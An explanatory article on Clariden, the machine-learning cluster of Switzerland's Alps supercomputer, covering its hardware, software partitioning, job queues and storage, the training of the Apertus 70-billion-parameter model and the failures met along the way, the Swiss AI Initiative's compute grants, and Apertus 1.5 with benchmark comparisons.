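# Clariden, the machine-learning partition of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer

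## What Clariden is and how it is divided from the rest of Alps

Clariden is a machine-learning cluster in Lugano, Switzerland. It is part of Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), a unit of the university ETH Zurich. A supercomputer is a large set of servers, or nodes, on a network fast enough for thousands of them to work on one problem. Clariden's main users are researchers in the Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH Zurich leads with its sister university EPFL. They used it to train the Apertus language models, which they released in September 2025. They published the training code and the data recipe along with the weights, the numbers that a model learns. This makes Apertus fully open, whereas an open-weight model comes with only its weights.

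Training a language model takes several stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict text, which it receives as tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend. Both stages run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and researchers measure computing time in GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour). During a long run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which a stopped run can resume. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) connects the Apertus project with governments' wish for "sovereign" AI. Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to control the digital systems and data it depends on.

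### The GH200 node

Every compute node in Clariden holds four NVIDIA GH200 chips. A GH200, or Grace Hopper chip, joins two processors in one module: Grace, a general-purpose processor with 72 Arm cores, and Hopper, a GPU. CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* lists 128 GB of LPDDR5X memory for Grace and 96 GB of HBM3 memory for Hopper. LPDDR5X uses little power but is comparatively slow. HBM3 is stacked beside the GPU and is much faster, so a training program keeps as much of its most-used data as possible in the node's 384 GB of HBM3.

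On many older GPU servers, a program has to copy data between CPU and GPU memory before using it. The GH200's link lets Grace and Hopper address each other's memory directly, and the hardware ensures that both read the same values. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024), a study of the chip on Alps, describes how this single memory system extends across all four chips of a node.

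A GPU can send data six times as fast to another GPU in its own node as to one in a different node, and anyone who spreads a model over many nodes has to account for the difference. *Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication* (2024) gives a bandwidth of 1.2 terabits per second between any two GPUs in the same node. To reach other nodes, each GPU has one network card with a bandwidth of 200 gigabits per second on Slingshot-11, the HPE network that connects all of Alps.

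### Clariden's size

Alps has 2,688 GH200 nodes, with 10,752 GH200 chips in total, and 1,320 nodes with AMD processors or older NVIDIA GPUs, according to CSCS's *Alps Hardware*. In late October 2026, CSCS's user guide *Clariden* listed about 1,200 GH200 nodes with 4,800 GPUs for the cluster, or about 45% of the GH200 chips. Daint, the main GPU cluster for other scientific computing, had 1,022 nodes according to CSCS's *Daint*, and Santis, the cluster for climate and weather, had 302 according to CSCS's *Santis*. The remaining GH200 nodes, roughly 160, are presumably for smaller clusters, tests and repairs.

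Published node counts vary. *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure* (Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess, 2025) lists about 1,300 nodes for machine-learning users. A sample listing in the Clariden guide shows 1,359 nodes in one queue and 1,384 in another. *The Alps System at CSCS*, from the Swiss climate-modelling centre C2SM, still listed about 430 nodes for Santis in early 2026.

The figures disagree mainly because CSCS moves nodes between clusters, but some are also out of date. The sample listing lacks two of the queues described in the same guide, so it probably dates from before CSCS introduced them. It cannot describe the autumn of 2026, because 1,384 nodes in Clariden plus the current numbers in Daint and Santis would total 2,708, twenty more than exist. Any figure for Clariden is therefore meaningful only with a date. The figure of 10,752 chips is for all of Alps.

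### How software divides the machine

Clariden has the same type of node as Daint and is on the same network. Software separates the two clusters. CSCS calls each such division a vCluster, short for versatile software-defined cluster, and ran 16 of them in 2025.

The idea came from problems with an earlier machine, Piz Daint, where all users shared one set of system software that the vendor delivered in large bundles. According to Martinasso and colleagues, an update could change compilers and libraries all at once, forcing scientists to rebuild and re-test their programs, and installing it closed the machine for hours or days. This arrangement poorly suited both a national weather service, which must deliver forecasts on time, and an AI researcher who wants this month's version of a library.

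Cloud companies deal with a similar problem by using virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers that run on real ones. CSCS instead gives each vCluster real nodes to avoid the loss of performance that virtual machines cause. Three layers of software divide Alps into vClusters.

The infrastructure layer determines how nodes are grouped. The management system of Alps labels each node, and nodes with the same label form a group that engineers can restart or change without affecting other nodes. Each node starts from an image that contains little more than the core of the operating system, drivers and hardware libraries. If a cluster needs isolation, the network switches can confine its traffic to a virtual network.

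The service-management layer turns these bare nodes into a usable cluster. Engineers describe each vCluster in a text file of about 100 lines, which lists ten to twenty services and the exact version of each. One service might be Slurm, which queues jobs and assigns nodes to them; another mounts the storage. An automated pipeline builds a small temporary copy of the cluster on a few nodes and tests it. If the tests pass, an operator can start a second pipeline that installs the services on the real nodes. Nobody edits a running cluster by hand. To change one, engineers revise the text file, have it reviewed and run it through the pipelines again.

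The user-environment layer, the part that researchers see, consists of Slurm, tools for running their own software, and a web interface through which other programs can submit jobs.

To move a node from Daint to Clariden, CSCS engineers change the node's label in the infrastructure layer and trigger a reconfiguration in the service-management layer. Software in that second layer then removes the Daint services from the node and installs Clariden's. CSCS used this method to enlarge the cluster temporarily during the Apertus training, and Coles and colleagues call it "still a manual operational process". The installation is automatic, so the manual part seems to be deciding on the move and starting it. There are plausible reasons to keep a person involved. Martinasso and colleagues warn that changes to Slurm need extra care because nodes have to pass from one version of the scheduler to another.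 Each vCluster also has its own Slurm, and there is no common queue for balancing the needs of climate scientists against those of AI researchers.

A service on each cluster also checks nodes before and after every job. If a node is faulty, the service tries to restart it, and if that fails, removes it from the cluster until it is repaired. This is another reason the node counts change over time.

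Dividing Alps this way takes staff time. Martinasso and colleagues concede that the layers make failures harder to trace and that small clusters can take a lot of work to maintain. The separation is also incomplete. Clusters share file systems, and Coles and colleagues found that unrelated work elsewhere on Alps could slow a training run.

### A job from login to execution

Clariden is the larger cluster in CSCS's Machine Learning Platform, which also includes a smaller cluster, storage and support. According to CSCS's *Machine learning platform*, a project's leader invites a researcher, who creates an account with multi-factor authentication and then connects over SSH, a secure remote terminal, through a gateway machine to one of Clariden's login nodes. Login nodes are for preparing work, and since August 2026 CSCS has limited how much computing anyone can do on them.

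Researchers usually bring their software in a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this choice: people in machine learning already know containers, and they can add a new library without waiting for the computing centre. The paper's six-line sample job requests 64 nodes from Slurm, with four processes on each node, one per GPU. It then starts a training program inside a container described in a separate short text file.

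Slurm puts the job in a queue. According to CSCS's *Slurm*, a job's priority on Alps depends on how much of their quarterly allocations its project and other projects have used, and it rises as the job waits so that old jobs don't get stuck. Short jobs can run on idle nodes while Slurm gathers enough for a large one. A running job has its nodes to itself, so a program that needs one GPU occupies all four on its node. Santis has let jobs share a node since August 2026. When the container starts, CSCS's software adds the node's GPU drivers and network libraries so the program inside can use the hardware at full speed.

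Code sits in a 50 GB home directory, and the lasting copies of datasets and results belong in the project store, which CSCS backs up. Before a run, the researcher copies the training data to scratch, a temporary workspace without backups. There are several scratch systems, including Iopsstor and Capstor. Iopsstor consists of solid-state drives and suits training data, which a program reads in small pieces and in random order. Capstor consists of 8,480 hard disks and suits checkpoints, which are large files that a program writes from beginning to end.

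CSCS's *Alps Storage* lists a higher peak read speed for Capstor (1.19 terabytes per second) than for Iopsstor (0.78). But Iopsstor can perform 8.6 million separate read operations per second, compared with Capstor's 1.5 million, and this rate matters more for shuffled training data. CSCS deletes files that nobody has accessed for 14 days on Iopsstor or 30 days on Capstor, so researchers have to copy anything worth keeping to the project store. A project can also apply for a data cache, a shared area on Iopsstor without automatic deletion, so that its members don't each need a private copy of the same dataset.

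### Queues and interrupted jobs

Clariden has six queues, which Slurm calls partitions. These were the rules in October 2026:

| Queue | Nodes per job | Time limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| highprio | more than 128 | 3 days | large jobs of selected projects |
| preemptable | 1–128 | 24 hours | production work that a highprio job can stop |
| normal | 1–128 | 12 hours | production work that highprio jobs cannot stop |
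| debug | 1–4 | 1.5 node-hours | short tests |
| low | 1–10 | 6 hours | projects that have used up their credit early |
| xfer | 1 | 24 hours | data transfer |

The node ranges of the first three queues are a usage policy that Slurm does not enforce. To start a job of more than 128 nodes (over 512 GPUs) on a busy cluster without stopping other jobs, Slurm would have to hold nodes idle as smaller jobs finished, until enough were free. With highprio, it can stop running jobs to free the nodes at once. CSCS says the queue makes better use of the machine because it shortens start-up time.

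Researchers can submit smaller jobs to either normal or preemptable, which have the same priority. Preemptable jobs can use most of the cluster's nodes and run for twice as long, but they may be interrupted to make room for other jobs. An interrupted job receives a TERM signal, the standard request to a program to shut down, and a script that catches the signal can end the work in an orderly way. Slurm puts the job back in the queue only if the researcher asked for this on submission. The requeued job keeps its priority and its job number, so a carelessly written script will overwrite the output of the first attempt.

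When a job stops, it loses the work done since its last checkpoint. If a job on 128 nodes has run for two hours since saving a checkpoint and cannot save another before it ends, it loses 256 node-hours, or 1,024 GPU-hours.

### Bristen

Clariden is poorly suited to some machine-learning work. Preparing a dataset may need little GPU power, and some programs run only on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers, while Clariden's are Arm. CSCS has a second cluster for such work, Bristen, which researchers use for data processing, development and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). In August 2026, Bristen had 32 nodes, each with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, an older type than Clariden's (CSCS, *Bristen*).

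Slurm is poorly suited to inference because an inference service has to stay up, and a Slurm job ends when it reaches its time limit. Coles and colleagues reported in April 2026 that CSCS was moving Bristen to Kubernetes, which keeps services running and restarts them when they fail. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes the method for Alps nodes in general. Engineers first define a vCluster, and a script then configures each node to join a Kubernetes cluster. The move was apparently not complete by August, when the Bristen guide still described a single Slurm queue with a 24-hour limit.

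### Installation and world ranking

CSCS installed the first part of Alps, 1,024 nodes without GPUs, in 2020 and chose the GH200 design in the same year, but the chips took much longer to arrive. *A Journey to Provide GH200* (Klein, Schulthess and colleagues, 2025) recounts that CSCS put up 21 cabinets in the last quarter of 2023, before it had any GH200 nodes. That autumn's trials took place at the Chippewa factory, where CSCS staff went in November to measure how much power the real hardware drew. They returned with a new plan to spread the same number of nodes across 24 cabinets, each seven-eighths full, so that every GPU could have more power.

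The first GH200 hardware reached Lugano on 24 January 2024 and the last on 4 June. Alps passed its acceptance tests in July. ETH Zurich inaugurated the system on 14 September (ETH Zurich, *New research infrastructure*, 2024).

By then Alps was already in the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. In June 2024, while it was still being installed, it ranked 6th with 270 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That November, with all its GH200 nodes, it reached about 435 petaflops and ranked 7th. It has fallen in the ranking since then because other countries have built larger machines. It was 8th in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) and 10th in the June edition, TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) reported the same 10th place in November 2026, still with 434.9 petaflops.

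The rank is a poor guide to AI training. Inside IT reports, citing the list's compilers, that much of the newest hardware goes into AI data centres rather than supercomputers. The Top500 also ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge system of equations with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Physical simulations often need this accuracy because rounding errors can build up over many steps. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, and their training commonly uses 16-bit formats such as BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. These numbers take a quarter of the memory of 64-bit numbers, and the GPU can process far more of them per second.

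CSCS lists Alps's BF16 performance as 10 exaflops (10,000 petaflops), 23 times its Top500 score. That ratio is somewhat too high, because the Top500 score was measured, while the 10 exaflops looks like a theoretical maximum. It works out to 930 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) per chip, close to the limit in NVIDIA's specification. Clariden's proportional share would be about 4.5 exaflops, and a real training run gets well below that.

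## How a 70-billion-parameter model was trained on Clariden

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (individual weights). Researchers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and other institutions designed the models, and CSCS engineers adapted the machine to train them. Preparations began in 2024. Pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, with the 70-billion-parameter model finishing first, and the team released both models in early September. Nobody had run a complete language-model project of this size on Alps before. Coles and colleagues attribute most of the problems to the software layers between the model and the hardware.

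### Preparing 15 trillion tokens

The team downloaded most of its text from existing archives. Some researchers also ran large web crawls from CSCS, for example to fetch current robots.txt files, in which website owners list the crawlers they refuse. CSCS has a 400-gigabit internet connection, and the volume of requests looked to outside providers like an attempt to knock servers offline. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, scientists in unrelated fields would have lost access to outside services. CSCS forbids web crawling on Alps and, according to Schuppli and colleagues, monitors outgoing traffic for it.

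Turning the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, but it put so much load on the shared storage that other users had trouble reaching their files. It produced 63 TB of data in about 2,800 files, or roughly four bytes per token. Two bytes per token would not have been enough, because the Apertus vocabulary has 131,072 entries and a two-byte number can distinguish only 65,536.

The team originally planned to train the model on 9 trillion tokens. *Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), explains how they could extend the run to 15 trillion while it was under way. Many training schedules gradually shrink the model's updates towards an end point fixed in advance. The Apertus schedule kept the size of the updates constant and reduced it only in a final phase, which could start at any time.

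### Dividing the model among GPUs

The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than the 96 GB of memory on a Clariden GPU. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, because the software also stores gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and running averages of past gradients. The team used a modified version of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, and divided the work in three ways at once.

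Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices into pieces and gives one piece to each GPU. The GPUs work on the same tokens and have to combine their partial results in every layer, which would be slow across the network. The team fixed the number of pieces at four to keep this traffic on the fast links inside a node.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different nodes, and each node passes its output to the next. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers. When the team later trained it on longer texts, they used a pipeline of eight stages, with ten layers per node. Each copy of the model then filled eight nodes, with a total of 32 GPUs. This was also the smallest number of GPUs with enough memory in the team's scaling tests.

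Data parallelism runs many copies of the model on different text. After each step the copies average their gradients, so they stay identical. With 32 GPUs per copy, 2,048 GPUs hold 64 copies and 4,096 GPUs hold 128. For long texts, the team also used context parallelism, which splits a single text among GPUs.

The 70-billion-parameter run began on 2,048 GPUs with a batch of 8.4 million tokens, the amount of text the model processes between updates. After 4.4 trillion tokens, the team doubled both the number of GPUs and the batch. Each GPU still had the same amount of work per step, so its speed barely fell.

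### Time and GPU-hours

At full scale, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. At that speed, processing 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours, or 59 days on 4,096 GPUs. Coles and colleagues report that training took roughly three months and over 6 million GPU-hours.

Most of the extra time comes from starting on fewer GPUs. The first 4.4 trillion tokens would take 34 days on 2,048 GPUs, and the other 10.6 trillion would take 41 days on 4,096, or about 76 days in total (the two figures are rounded). That leaves around two weeks for restarts, slow early runs and interruptions.

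The GPU-hour totals are closer than they should be, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues' figure of about 6 million is an underestimate. They acknowledge that it omits failures, downtime, the loading of weights and the poor performance of the early runs. They estimate that repeating the run on a system already in working order would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which is almost 50% more. Their estimate of 5 GWh of electricity appears to be based on the same 90 days, since 4,096 chips drawing 560 watts each would use 4.95 GWh in that time. At the same power, 6 million GPU-hours would use only 3.4 GWh.

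The 8-billion-parameter model needed much less compute. At the roughly 7,000 tokens per second per GPU that the team measured midway through, it would need about 0.6 million GPU-hours for the same 15 trillion tokens.

### Compute and the share of peak speed

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations per parameter. For Apertus, 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

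Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations in each part of the model and arrived at 6.74 × 10²⁴, 7% more than the simple rule gives. That rule leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with the others in its text. By their formula, attention adds about 0.48 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to explain the difference.

Their total works out to 449 billion operations per token. At 723 tokens per second, each GPU performed 325 trillion useful operations per second (325 teraflops), which is 35% of the 930 teraflops per chip implied by CSCS's figure for the 16-bit performance of Alps. ISC's *Alps* (2025), the summary of a conference talk given during the campaign, gives average performance as "within 94% of peak". "Peak" here presumably means the best speed the run itself had reached, since it can hardly mean the chip's theoretical limit.

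Electrical power partly limited training speed, because the chips reached their power limit before they became too hot. CSCS gave users a Slurm option to turn on vBoost, an NVIDIA setting that slows the GPU's memory slightly and uses the saved power to run the processor cores faster. Language-model training benefited because it depends more on calculation speed than on memory speed.

The team also tried training the smaller model with 8-bit numbers. This sped up training by 26%, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's prediction error rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with 16-bit numbers.

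### The 80% scaling efficiency

Strong scaling measures how much faster a fixed amount of work gets done with more processors. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens and went from 32 GPUs to 4,096. With 128 times as many GPUs, training ran about 102 times as fast, an efficiency of 80%. Each GPU in the smallest test must have processed about 900 tokens per second, which corresponds to about 44% of the chip's peak, so most of the shortfall from peak at 4,096 GPUs was not caused by adding GPUs.

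A pipeline inherently loses some time because the last stage is idle until the first piece of text reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. In a simple pipeline with p stages and m pieces of text, this idle time equals (p − 1)/m of the working time. The batch contained 4,096 pieces of 4,096 tokens each. With eight stages and a single copy of the model, the idle time is 7/4,096, or 0.2%. With 128 copies, each pipeline gets only 32 pieces, and the idle time rises to 7/32, or 22%.

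To reduce this waste, the team made more use of virtual pipelining, which gives each GPU several short groups of layers instead of one long one. Work reaches the last GPU sooner, but nodes have to send each other more messages. The GPUs were also exchanging gradients in many small messages, each with its own fixed delay, so the team merged them into fewer, larger ones.

### The main failures

In early production runs, the same model with the same settings could train at quite different speeds, and jobs often crashed. Several faults overlapped, which made each one harder to find.

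One problem was that copies of old files filled GPU memory. Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory in case a program needs them again, and on a GH200 this can include the GPU's memory. Linux should clear these copies when a program needs the space, but a defect in how the operating system and GPU driver interacted often prevented it. Training jobs then ran out of memory on seemingly random nodes. CSCS began flushing the copies before each job and rejected any node where a test could not allocate at least 90% of GPU memory. The copies could still build up during a long run until a later NVIDIA driver, version 570, solved the problem.

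The worst crashes came from a race condition in Linux, an error that occurs only when two processors perform certain operations in a particular order. One processor could discard a record of memory use while another was still using it, which crashed the node. Popple (2022) had described and fixed the bug in *mm/mmu_notifier.c* three years earlier, noting that one had to be "pretty unlucky" to hit it, but Alps was still running a version of Linux from 2021.

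Klein and colleagues report that a training job on 512 nodes, with 2,048 GPUs, was failing about every two hours. That averages one crash per node every 43 days, which would be easy to miss on a single machine. The job also failed often for its size. *Handling Hardware Failures During Training* (2026), a webinar by the company Clockwork.io, cites Meta research that found 7.9 hours between failures with 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours with 16,384.

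CSCS engineers wrote a corrected version of the faulty function and altered the NVIDIA driver to use it, rather than wait for a new operating system. Jobs then ran for about 24 hours, their full time limit, and Klein and colleagues counted no node failures in the week from 30 April to 7 May 2025. They projected savings of a month of training and about 1 million Swiss francs. The same update switched off a driver feature that automatically moved data between CPU and GPU memory and was overloading certain processor cores. That feature mainly made jobs slow and erratic, so the corrected Linux function probably caused the drop in crashes.

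Interference from other jobs on the shared storage caused much of the remaining variation in speed, and thousands of training processes reading the same files made it worse. The team moved the training data to solid-state drives and sent checkpoints to hard disks. It also moved a cache of compiled GPU code from shared storage into each node's own memory, because processes had been overwriting one another's entries and crashing. Some storage problems returned when the 8-billion-parameter model started training, because it processed text much faster even though it ran on fewer nodes.

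The network fault appeared only in large jobs. Small control requests, which manage the transfer of bigger messages, travelled in the same traffic class as ordinary data. When the network was congested, they queued behind that data and delayed the operations in which all GPUs combine their results. CSCS and its industry partners found the cause by timing these operations at different job sizes. They changed libfabric, the library through which programs use the network, to send the control requests in a separate traffic class. The fix is publicly available from version 2.2.

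Hernández-Cano and colleagues saw no major jumps in prediction error during the main runs. The 70-billion-parameter model once produced an invalid number, probably because of a hardware fault, so the team returned to a checkpoint and repeated the training steps from there.

### Checkpoints every 250 steps

Frequent checkpoints take time to write, while rare ones mean more lost work after a crash. The Young–Daly formula balances the two costs. If a checkpoint delays training by C seconds and failures come M seconds apart on average, a run with checkpoints every W seconds spends a share C/W of its time on writing them. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further W/(2M). The total is lowest when the two shares are equal:

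W = √(2 × C × M)

The Apertus team used this formula when it chose to save a checkpoint every 250 steps. At full scale a step took about 5.7 seconds, so the interval was roughly 24 minutes, or 4.2 billion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the inputs only as "a few seconds" of delay and "a few hours" between failures. With five seconds and three hours, the formula gives an interval of five and a half minutes, far shorter than the team's. It gives 24 minutes for a delay of 12 seconds and one failure a day, which is closer to how the system behaved after the Linux repair.

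The exact interval between checkpoints matters little when failures are rare. If each save delays training by five seconds and there is one failure a day, saving every 24 minutes loses 1.2% of the run, compared with 1.1% at the ideal interval. With a failure every two hours, the same schedule would lose about 10%, not counting the time to restart.

The training program wrote checkpoints in the background, which slowed training only briefly. Each job queued its successor so that the run could continue past the time limit. Slurm sent each job a warning a few minutes before its time was up so that it could save a last checkpoint. CSCS also raised the time limit to 48 hours. It kept spare nodes in the queue so that a job could restart after a hardware failure without waiting for a repair.

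### A rare bug on 256 nodes

Researchers also used Alps for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model writes answers, receives scores for them and learns to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. This requires running several copies of the model to generate answers alongside the training. The open-source package VeRL started several answer-generating programs on each node and gave each a random port, a number that directs network messages to the right program. Occasionally two programs on the same node got the same port, and the job failed.

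Coles and colleagues put the chance of a collision at about 0.6% at small scale and roughly 78% on 256 nodes. The two figures are consistent if 0.6% is the risk for each node. Each node would then avoid a collision with a probability of 0.994, so the chance of at least one collision on 256 nodes would be 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶, or about 79%. On 1,024 nodes it would be 99.8%.

A developer testing on one node would need 167 attempts on average to see this bug once, and would probably dismiss it as a glitch. On 256 nodes, it made long runs impractical until CSCS engineers fixed it. An NVIDIA library that compiles GPU code when a job starts caused a similar problem during pretraining. It crashed only occasionally in small tests, but large jobs almost always failed to start until the engineers built a container with a newer version of the library.

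Settings that worked on a few nodes could also fail on hundreds. VeRL had every GPU load its own copy of the 150 GB model from storage, which overwhelmed the file system. The engineers changed it so that one process read the model and passed it to the others over the network.

### Moving nodes to meet the deadline

During the Apertus campaign, Clariden was temporarily enlarged to about 1,500 nodes, some 300 more than in late 2026, which sped up training before the planned release. At other times, urgent projects took most of Alps, but CSCS guaranteed the 70-billion-parameter run enough nodes to keep making progress. The competing teams included some preparing entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing research. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling system. Coles and colleagues conclude that plans for projects of this size should allow for such events.

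Because Alps is divided into clusters, CSCS could also postpone updates on the training nodes, and the machine-learning engineers could repair those nodes without waiting for the colleagues who managed the rest of the system.

CSCS planned to move even more nodes for the next Gordon Bell competition. Its *Gordon Bell runs 2026* describes a plan to enlarge Clariden to 2,300 nodes for six days in April 2026 by shrinking Daint and closing Santis. CSCS allowed about five hours for the change. Competitors would have Clariden to themselves for ten hours a day, and other users, including an Apertus training project with 600 reserved nodes, could run jobs at night.

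### What CSCS changed afterwards

CSCS engineers had spent months investigating bugs that newer software had already fixed. Klein and colleagues concluded that CSCS had to stop depending on the operating system bundle from HPE, the manufacturer of Alps, because the bundle's Linux version and drivers were too old for the GH200. By April 2026, Clariden ran version 590 of the NVIDIA driver, while Daint still ran version 550, the series that had caused trouble in 2025.

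CSCS is also developing a tool that tests nodes just before a large job starts. It can check for overheated GPUs, occupied memory or a slow network connection, and stop the job before it wastes thousands of GPU-hours. Several research teams had already written their own versions.

Another new tool estimates how fully a program uses the GPU. The usual utilisation figure shows only how much of the time a GPU was busy, so it can be high even when most of the chip is idle. CSCS is also assembling sets of temperature, network and storage measurements that engineers can compare with a job's speed when it suddenly drops. During the campaign, engineers often had to gather such data from scratch while a deadline approached.

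Work after pretraining needs other services. By April 2026, CSCS had set aside about a dozen Alps nodes for inference and for fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular task with further training. *Beyond Pre-Training* outlines a "one-click" service in which a user would choose a model and upload a dataset, and an automated process would do the rest. CSCS was still working out what it would require.

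## The Swiss AI Initiative and its models

ETH Zurich and EPFL started the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023, a month before the first GH200 chips reached Lugano. The public launch followed in March 2024. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call* (2026), CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU-hours on Alps. The ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes that includes both universities, added 20 million Swiss francs. The universities aimed to build transparent language models and avoid leaving the field "to a few multinational corporations", according to the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024).

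They planned to use the ten million GPU-hours within twelve months. The Swiss AI Initiative gives an earlier end date for this first phase, September 2024. That would have been a tight schedule, because the last chips arrived in June. Using ten million GPU-hours between then and the end of September would have required about 3,500 GPUs running continuously.

A steering committee appoints the scientific leads and decides on resources and direction. ETH Zurich and EPFL have equal votes, and CSCS sends an observer. Some leads cover a field of application (science, health, education, climate or robotics), and others cover general problems such as security and alignment. The three leads for language models, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, also run the Apertus project.

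The two universities have since created the Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership between their AI centres, to support this work over the long term. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the institute runs the initiative, which includes over 800 researchers at more than ten institutions.

### Grants of computing time

In 2026 the initiative planned to grant 10 to 20 million GPU-hours. Clariden's 4,800 GPUs could supply 42 million a year running continuously, so the grants would use about a quarter to a half of the cluster's capacity. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026) describes two ways to apply. Projects that need more than 500,000 GPU-hours can apply twice a year for one-year grants. Small projects can apply at any time for up to 32,000 GPU-hours over six months, and reviewers decide monthly.

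The main applicant for a large grant must be a professor or senior researcher at a Swiss public institution. Projects should produce open models, software or data. For the second large call, in 2025, EPFL also offered 2 million francs for staff and expenses, and a total of 48 months of engineers' time, shared among all the projects.

The third large call distributed 8.5 million GPU-hours. The EPFL AI Center announced this total but not the number of projects. If each project received more than 500,000 GPU-hours, there were at most 16. Applications for the fourth call closed on 14 September 2026.

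### Apertus 1.0 and what full openness allows

About 40% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models are in languages other than English. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company and strategic partner of the initiative, put the number of languages in the training data at more than 1,000, while Hernández-Cano and colleagues put it at about 1,800. Schlag (2026), in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, describes the models as conversational in dozens of languages.

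Blocking AI crawlers today does not remove the copies that older crawls saved, so the Apertus team applied current robots.txt files retroactively and also deleted objecting sites' pages from older archives. According to Schlag, this removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The filter works site by site, so a copy of an article on a site without such a block could still get through. The team also removed personal information and trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation to make it harder for a model to memorise long passages.

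Outsiders can check whether a particular website or test question was in Apertus's training data, and can go through its intermediate checkpoints to find out when a behaviour first appeared. When a developer releases only a model's weights, outsiders can test its answers but can't look up what it was trained on. The Apertus team has also published a charter of principles for the model's behaviour. During post-training, other AI models graded Apertus's answers against this charter, so a company that disagrees with a principle can change it and repeat that stage.

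The models in the latest release, Apertus 1.5, sometimes produce answers that name another company as their developer. The team searched its post-training data and found no text that would train the models to do this. It now suspects that the cause is subtler traces in material generated by other AI models. Because the data is open, outsiders can test that explanation.

*Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, grades the training-data summary that the team wrote using the EU's template. The summary scored 87% for transparency in the part about the document itself, but only 48% for the clarity of its general information.

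Although the models are fully open, their training is not easy to repeat. A second run of the larger model would take an estimated 8.8 million GPU-hours, more than the initiative gave to all the projects in its third large call combined.

### Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after training the larger of the existing models on 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion more. The technical report it promised at the release came out in October. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing time allocated to the whole project at 9 million GPU-hours, almost as much as the initiative's founding budget.

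The new models accept images and sound. Separate programs convert each picture or recording into tokens from an added vocabulary of 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes, which the model then processes just like text. During the first stage of training, the models also learned to predict these codes, which let the team use pictures without captions. The finished models can produce only text. Training of the 70-billion-parameter model stopped before it had gone through all the image and audio data, and on most image tests this model is hardly better than the smaller one.

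The context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, grew fourfold to 262,144 tokens, enough for about 109 minutes of audio. But the models perform poorly with a full context. On RULER, which tests finding and combining facts in long inputs, the larger model's score falls from 92% at about 8,000 tokens to 46% at about 256,000. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scores 95% at the longer length.

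Users can also switch on a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This raises the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 51% to 71%, and the larger model's from 64% to 74%. Thinking doesn't work with tool use, in which a model calls other programs such as a search engine. None of the examples in the team's fine-tuning data combined the two.

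### Scores beside other open models

Xu and colleagues compare the larger model with OLMo 3.1, a fully open model from the American institute Ai2, and with open-weight models from Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen). These are some of the results, in percent and with thinking switched off:

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
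|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
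| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

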